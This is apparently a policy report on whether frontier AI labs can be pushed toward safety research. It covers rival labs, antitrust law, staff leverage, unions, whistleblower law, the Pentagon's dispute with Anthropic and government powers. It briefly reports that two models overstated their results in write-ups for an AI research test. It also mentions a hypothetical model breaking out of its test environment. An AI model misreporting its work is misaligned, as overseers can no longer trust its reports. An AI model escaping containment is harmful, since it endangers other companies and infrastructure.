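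Rivals also give a lab a convenient excuse for continuing. Its leader can say that stopping would only help a less careful company, and may be right, but every other leader can say the same. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

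### Can a leading lab change the others?

Amodei argues that a leading lab can improve its rivals' behaviour through what he calls a "race to the top". When a new employee has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic can also publish safety methods for others to use.

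Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators shows that rivals sometimes follow another lab's example. But this practice was fairly easy to copy, because giving evaluators access takes no chips away from capability research. No rival appears to have responded to Anthropic's six-week delay by delaying as well.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws other labs into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also worries that job applicants praise whatever practice they think will get them hired, which would give rival labs a false idea of what matters to researchers.

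Sharing safety results has fewer drawbacks, since a rival that uses them does not have to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment problems in 2025. OpenAI's charter goes much further. If a careful project came close to building human-level AI first, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That would be an enormous redirection, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and so far it has kept competing.

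### What competition law allows

Labs could solve part of the problem by slowing down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect the labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

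Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways labs might work together: testing each other's models, reporting incidents, pooling compute for safety research, or agreeing to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. Joint testing and shared research look fairly easy to defend legally, because they leave each company free to compete. An agreement to pause is much closer to a restriction on output, so the agreements that would most slow frontier AI development are probably the hardest to defend.

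Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust lawsuit can stop labs from cooperating even when they would win. In 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on when competitors could work together. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety cooperation that year. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already fund research and exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

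Antitrust law does not prevent a lab from slowing down by itself. Anthropic needed no one's agreement to delay its training run, and any lab could move a tenth of its compute to safety research tomorrow. Amodei's second step involves coordination between labs, and he concedes that some forms of it would be "legally challenging" without government support. OpenAI also wants governments to help labs act together. American carmakers cut their production together in 1941 after a government office asked them to.

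## Can employees change what a lab does?

Employees have some power over a lab because leaders who fear falling behind rivals also have to worry about losing researchers to them. Employees have used this power to end a military contract and to bring back a dismissed chief executive, but no staff campaign seems to have moved a lab's compute from capability research to safety.

### Where staff power comes from

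Few people know how to train the largest models. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that leading researchers can get pay packages worth a billion dollars. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs for years. Steinhorn's interviewees support a union, so they have some interest in believing this, but the pay suggests they are right.

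Researchers who leave take knowledge the lab may never have written down, and they can use it elsewhere, so a threat to leave is serious. But leaving doesn't always reduce the danger to the public. Anthropic's founders, several of whom were worried about safety, left OpenAI in 2021 and built another frontier lab.

Employees see unreleased models and test results long before regulators do, and people listen to a warning from someone who has built the systems.

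*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who thinks staff leverage has never been very direct. In the researcher's view, employees exert it by pointing out a problem and making a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. If so, employees should find it much easier to stop a single contract than to slow capability research, because a lab expects that research to produce most of its future income.

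### What limits it

Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees own them only after working for a set time. Someone who resigns early gives up the unvested shares, and someone with vested shares loses money if a protest lowers the company's value. Employers can also pay people more to stay. By Lovely's account, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, three years after it bought the lab, because they had become worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised salaries and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

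Contracts can keep former employees quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested shares unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox published them.

A lab can usually replace a single employee, and its customers can usually switch to another lab. Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry had further weakened their position. That position changed a lot at Google between 2018 and 2026.

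### Project Maven and Google's return to military work

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI as part of Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

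The signatories were about 5% of Google's employees. The company could afford to do what they asked, since the contract was reportedly worth only $9 million at first, although executives hoped it would lead to larger ones.

The Pentagon carried on with other companies. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft as Google's successors, while Lovely names Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software. The employees changed Google's business but did not stop the military from using AI in this way.

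Google's restraint did not last either. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the terms barred both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. A clause like that makes it much harder for a company to give in to its staff later. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against its work for Israel.

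In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. The signers were about 0.3 percent of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company, compared with roughly 5 percent in 2018. The firings probably frightened some people out of signing, so the smaller share doesn't prove that fewer employees objected. But with fewer signatures, executives had less reason to fear resignations.

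### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

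No other group of AI workers has used so much leverage so quickly. It helped that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, so they could leave without losing their pay or access to chips. Other investors also wanted Altman back. And the employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

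Many employees probably thought they were saving the company from a reckless board, so it would be too simple to say that they chose money over safety. The board had barely explained why it removed Altman, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said the reason was not any specific disagreement about safety. Still, the employees used their leverage to remove directors whose job was to put the public's interest first, and they asked for no safety commitment in return.

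Staff who wanted more safety research would have a harder time. They would need an employer that had enough chips and was willing to hire several hundred of them for slower, more careful work, and investors would probably oppose them. When Jan Leike resigned over OpenAI's safety priorities in May 2024, several colleagues left around the same time, but staff did not make a second mass threat to quit.

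### The Pentagon letters of 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees at Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We will not be divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands too. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google soon after the letter appeared. By 10 March there were almost 900, and Lovely later put the total above 1,000. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, with demands similar to the letter's.

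Neither OpenAI nor Google did what their employees asked. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was working on a Pentagon contract with the safeguards Anthropic wanted. But hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI signed a deal that seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Google signed its own deal in April. Anthropic was the only leading lab to hold out, and its leaders had taken that position themselves.

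On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's legal case. The government had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the employees argued that this would damage the whole American AI industry. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in May.

People at rival companies rarely support each other like this, but the brief was much easier to sign than the letter. It made no demands on the signatories' employers, who also had reason to dislike a government that could blacklist an AI company over a contract dispute. Lovely criticises Dean, who had spoken out against mass surveillance during the dispute, for staying silent afterwards about what the government might do with Google's technology.

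### The union drive at DeepMind

In May 2026 some of Google DeepMind's London staff tried to form the first union at a frontier lab. These staff, who were members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), voted by 98 percent to ask Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, jointly. Google had not balloted the whole workforce, and the CWU did not say how many people had voted, so the result is weak evidence of what most of the office thought.

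The members wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They had some reason to distrust a voluntary promise. Lovely reports that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to keep the lab's technology away from militaries and to create an ethics board, which met once.

Google declined to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the two sides had 20 working days for the talks and could extend that period. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) predicted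 a formal ballot within months.

The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn said it was coming soon. It would cover about 1,200 people, and the unions need more votes in favour than against. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new law has also given a separate union, Prospect, access to Google's British offices to recruit members.

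#### What a union could bargain over

Winning the ballot may not give the staff what they want. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), Google said the request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Managers still maintain that a union could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies people work on. They have a good legal argument, because pay, hours and holiday are all that British law requires an employer to discuss after compulsory recognition. Bargaining over anything else needs Google's agreement. The Lucas Aerospace stewards faced the same obstacle in the 1970s when they tried to bargain over what their company made.

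A recognised union could still help. It could organise a lawful strike over pay or hours, and Google might offer employees a right to refuse certain projects to avoid the strike. The union would also represent members who spoke up.

#### Research strikes

Some members have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini but continue making minor updates so that managers would not notice. This idea comes closer to redirection than the others because it targets capability research. But the withheld effort would go into safety work only if people chose to put it there.

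A secret strike is also a poor bargaining tool, because Google can't respond to pressure it doesn't know about. British law protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has held a ballot and given the employer notice, so anyone caught would probably have little protection. An open strike would have more effect. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer who took part in the union drive, argues that labs could not withstand one because systems like Gemini need constant maintenance, but nobody has tested this at a frontier lab.

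### Asking the government instead

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", the largest staff statement of the year. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The next day, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories.

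The employees did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Experts told Nolan that a lab that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, so staff wanted a neutral body that could check every company and hold them all to the same rules.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because staff could have asked the government for common rules while also asking their employers for more safety research.

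The list of names suggests why they did not. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Junior employees therefore risked little by signing, and their bosses had no demand to resist. The letter is good evidence that worry about automated AI research is widespread inside the labs, but much weaker evidence on whether employees can change what an unwilling employer does.

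By early December the American government did not appear to have started the effort that employees had asked for in their letter. The labs did slow some of their work in the meantime, but OpenAI did so after security failures, and Anthropic's leaders decided on its six-week delay. The letter may have made those decisions easier to defend to colleagues and investors.

### Resigning in public

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

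According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far but expected the race to make labs cut corners.

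He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested in another two. This made it harder to accuse him of exaggerating the company's power to promote it. He still held shares in OpenAI, though, so he kept some financial interest in the industry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed in his job. If the most worried employees leave, the lab loses the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision, though their staying can reassure the public about a company whose plans they think are inadequate.

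Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced one that month, but it has not become law, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. The timing suggests that the resignation may have influenced him, but he gave other reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for stronger safeguards two days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation added publicity to a debate that was already under way.

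#### Liguori and the lifetime gag

Liguori left DeepMind on 20 October over its military contracts. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts her reasons with fears of an AI apocalypse. Liguori had worked in a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI, where her project was meant to cut the energy used by electricity grids. She came to call this work "building the nice face of the devil", because it let the company talk about doing good while still working for militaries. The arms industry would call Google's addition of such projects to its military work diversification.

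She had tried to change the company from the inside. She wrote to her team, asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a meeting and signed the petition to Pichai. A senior manager refused the discussion, and she said that news links she posted disappeared from internal channels if they contained the word "genocide".

After resigning, she published the clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that staff thought the clause could also silence warnings about AI safety. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. The company promised easier terms for new employees and, according to Steinhorn, was considering changing existing contracts.

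Liguori got Google to give up the clause, which may help later whistleblowers, but the military contracts she had resigned over stayed in place. Google lost little by giving up the clause, and suing a former employee for talking about war would have looked very bad.

### What whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who tell the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific danger. They give much less protection to someone who thinks a lawful research programme is too risky.

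California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes furthest in the United States to protect whistleblowers at AI labs. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

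The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an ordinary pretraining researcher. They must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Coxon probably met neither condition, so the act would probably not have protected Coxon's posts. An older California law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but building superintelligence is not illegal, so reporting that alone would not be protected.

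Congress does not appear to have passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. For now, employees have to rely on general laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic since the company went public in November. It might protect a researcher who reported that Anthropic had misled investors about a safety test, but it would not protect one who reported a dangerous plan that they thought the company had described accurately.

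The European Union protects more people. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. If an employer punishes someone after they make a report, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Whistleblowers can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

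DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. Google's clause therefore could not lawfully have prevented a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. Even so, few employees would want to test that in court against a company worth trillions of dollars.

None of these laws gives employees a general right to choose safer projects or specifies how a lab must use its chips. They could help a regulator find out that a lab had broken a safety rule, but only if such a rule already exists.

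### Is staff power near its peak?

Lovely argues that AI researchers should use their power soon because they are working to make themselves unnecessary. Once AI systems can do AI research on their own, a lab can buy more chips instead of persuading people to stay. The organisers in London told Steinhorn much the same, and they want to form a union before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable.

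In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, so an engineer whose main skill is writing code probably has less bargaining power than two years ago.

Inventing a better way to train a model is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to improve on existing training methods and compared their results with a recent human-devised method the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, so a lab relying on them would have needed people to check the work.

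This suggests that labs still needed their best researchers in the autumn of 2026. It is weak evidence of how long labs will keep needing them, because it covers a single research problem and both companies have since released stronger models. Two newer models did better in the same test, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. AI improved very quickly at mathematics once it began to make progress, and the same could happen in research on training methods.

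AI agents may increase employees' power before they reduce it. Suppose that each researcher directs agents that do 3.1 days of work a day, the ratio OpenAI reported in September, and that the agents can do nothing useful without that researcher's direction. If the researcher stays home for a day, the lab loses 4.1 days of work instead of one. The loss is much smaller if a colleague can take over the agents or if they can carry on alone. Nobody outside the labs knows which of these cases is more realistic.

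Employees' power could also become concentrated in fewer hands. Letters and unions depend on many people taking part, and automation is likely to replace routine programming before it replaces the judgement of senior researchers. Those researchers may become more valuable for a while, but they tend to own the most shares and be closest to the leadership.

Lovely expects AI workers to have real influence over Pentagon contracts but doubts that they can turn their employers away from automating AI research. The record so far supports this. Staff pressure led Google to let its Project Maven contract lapse, and led OpenAI to reinstate Sam Altman and later drop its non-disparagement clause. None of these changes restricted the labs' pursuit of more capable models.

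## Can governments redirect a lab?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" turned to Washington because a government can set rules that every company within its reach has to follow. Governments have seven main powers over a lab, and they have used most of them on AI in some form:

| Power | Main legal basis | Use on AI so far | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel | The US Defense Production Act of 1950 | Reporting orders under Biden, a threat to Anthropic under Trump | First towards safety, then towards military use |
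| Buy | Procurement and supply-chain law | Pentagon contracts, and the exclusion of Anthropic | Towards fewer limits on military use |
| Fund | Government budgets | Grants for safety research | Towards safety, on a small scale |
| License | Export-control law, and Chinese rules for public AI services | Licences for chips, security reviews of Chinese chatbots | Towards slower Chinese progress, and political control in China |
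| Attach conditions | State charity law | OpenAI's 2025 restructuring | Towards safety |
| Forbid | Export-control law, the EU's AI Act | Two Anthropic models suspended in June 2026 | Towards restricted release |
| Own | New legislation, or the purchase of shares | No frontier lab nationalised | None yet |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company let them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with both limits in place.

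That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made it so easy to gather information about Americans.

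On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The next day Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

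Amodei refused on 26 February. The following afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that already relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours, though some of its staff later backed Anthropic in court.

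Even so, officials kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

#### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Unlike an arms maker, Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth's ban on Anthropic's dealings with contractors was a much bigger threat, because it would have forced many of the company's other customers to choose between Anthropic and the military.

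Anthropic told the court that it might lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was asking the court for help, and a judge blocked the ban before anyone could measure the actual losses. Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

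#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older one covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under the 2018 law.

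In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

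The Washington court refused to suspend the other label in April, citing an "active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic could withhold functions the Pentagon wanted because it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that its motives made no difference under the 2018 law. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for secret sabotage, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice.

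The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the first orders. Trump and Hegseth announced them in posts attacking the company's politics, before officials had written their four-page risk assessment. The evidence is weaker for the decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, since any buyer might drop a supplier that refuses its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to do so, because it has reversed pro-government rulings by its own panels in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remains in effect for now.

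In September, while the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic was unresolved, its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A presidential memo in June had barred AI suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approved.

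The government therefore switched suppliers but did not get Anthropic to drop either limit. Officials also wanted Anthropic's newest work. In April, while the label was in dispute, they discussed using Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defence, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel safety work?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein describes two ways the government can use the Act to compel a company. A priority order puts the government ahead of the company's other customers, and officials use these orders regularly, including for software. The allocation power goes much further. Under it, the president can make a company accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services,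 and facilities" as he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminium in the 1950s but has hardly used it since, so nobody is sure how far it extends.

Under the Defense Production Act, Hegseth could have demanded Claude without the contractual limits or demanded that Anthropic retrain it. The first demand has the stronger legal case because it changes only the contract terms. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and federal regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that either demand would have been unprecedented. Hegseth did not use the Act.

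No president has used the Defense Production Act to order safety research, though its wording might allow it. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which could be threatened by a model that can break out of its test environment and hack other companies. Since the allocation power covers facilities, a president could in theory order a lab to give a tenth of its compute to safety research. The lab would argue that Congress never clearly authorised the president to run its research, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of officials who find sweeping powers in vague laws. A priority order to test a model's cyber abilities for the government would be easier to defend, because labs already do such tests.

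Even a valid order would secure only chips and working hours, and officials would still have to judge whether the research was any good.

The Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers may be more useful than its more drastic ones. In 2023 President Biden used them to make labs report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but another president could use the same powers to find out how labs divide their compute.

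The Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Officials used this provision during the pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. The provision might let labs agree to slow down together, which antitrust law now makes risky, but no administration appears to have tried using it for AI.

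When Hegseth made his threat, the Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026. The administration was still using it in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

### Suspended models and licensed chips

The government can stop a release quickly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export-control law, and Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight. Anthropic restored access several weeks later. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. According to Nolan, officials made these decisions with few rules and little transparency.

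This government action has constrained the leading American labs more directly than any other. But like Anthropic's own pause on releases, it apparently left the labs free to continue their research.

The government also controls the chips. Chinese labs had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. Since 19 November, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

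The rule could slow China's labs considerably. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

The rule weakens one argument against redirecting American labs, that Chinese rivals would catch up. A larger lead would give the labs time for more safety research, but they could just as easily use that time to extend their lead. The controls also make it harder to reach an agreement with China, whose government sees them as an attempt to hold the country back.

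### The conditions on OpenAI

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had an unusual chance to set terms for a frontier lab. OpenAI, which operates in California and is registered in Delaware, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit controlled the business, and state attorneys general are responsible for making sure charities use their assets for their stated purpose, so either could have gone to court to block the change.

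They agreed in October 2025 not to object, on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

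There is no public sign that the committee has ever halted a release. Its best opportunity so far was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, but the company presented this as its own decision. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses each model and the chief executive normally decides whether to release it. The committee may have influenced such decisions in private, and executives may be more careful knowing it could overrule them. Outsiders can't tell, because companies like OpenAI don't have to disclose much about how they are governed, as a law professor told Stokel-Walker.

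The power also comes late, because the lab has already spent the compute on training a model by the time it is ready for release. The attorneys general could have asked OpenAI to reserve a share of its compute for safety research, which would have given its 2023 pledge of 20 percent some legal force, but their published conditions don't include this.

Other states would find it hard to copy this approach. The attorneys general could set terms for OpenAI because it began as a charity and needed their consent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no charitable parent, so no attorney general can set terms for them in the same way.

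### What public money buys

The least coercive way for governments to encourage safety research is to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), partly because OpenAI and Microsoft contributed. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing time.

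In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, partly paid for by a private funder. The EU's AI Office offered about €9 million in 2025 for technical help in assessing the most serious risks of general-purpose models. Governments also pay for safety work in other ways. The British institute, for example, has a budget of around £66 million a year.

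The three programmes total less than $70 million over several years. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every 27 hours in the second quarter of 2026. Its spending on safety research is a fairer comparison. If safety research typically used 6 percent of research compute, and if all compute not used by paying customers went to research, Anthropic's safety compute cost about $390 million in the first half of the year. The true figure is probably lower, but it is still several times the programmes' total.

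These grants, which were never meant to redirect a lab, pay university researchers and small nonprofits, who can check the labs' claims without working for them. That independence is valuable, though contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft weaken it a little.

A government could try to pay a lab to redirect some of its compute. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, a tenth of its compute cost about $1.8 billion a year. That is roughly fifty times the funding for the whole Alignment Project, but a large country could afford it. The price would rise every year as the company's compute grew, and Anthropic would probably ask for more than the compute cost, because it earns about twice that amount from its customers.

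### Laws and proposed bans

The European Union has the broadest rules in force in the West. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine them and, if necessary, make them restrict or withdraw a model. It does not appear to have made any developer withdraw one yet.

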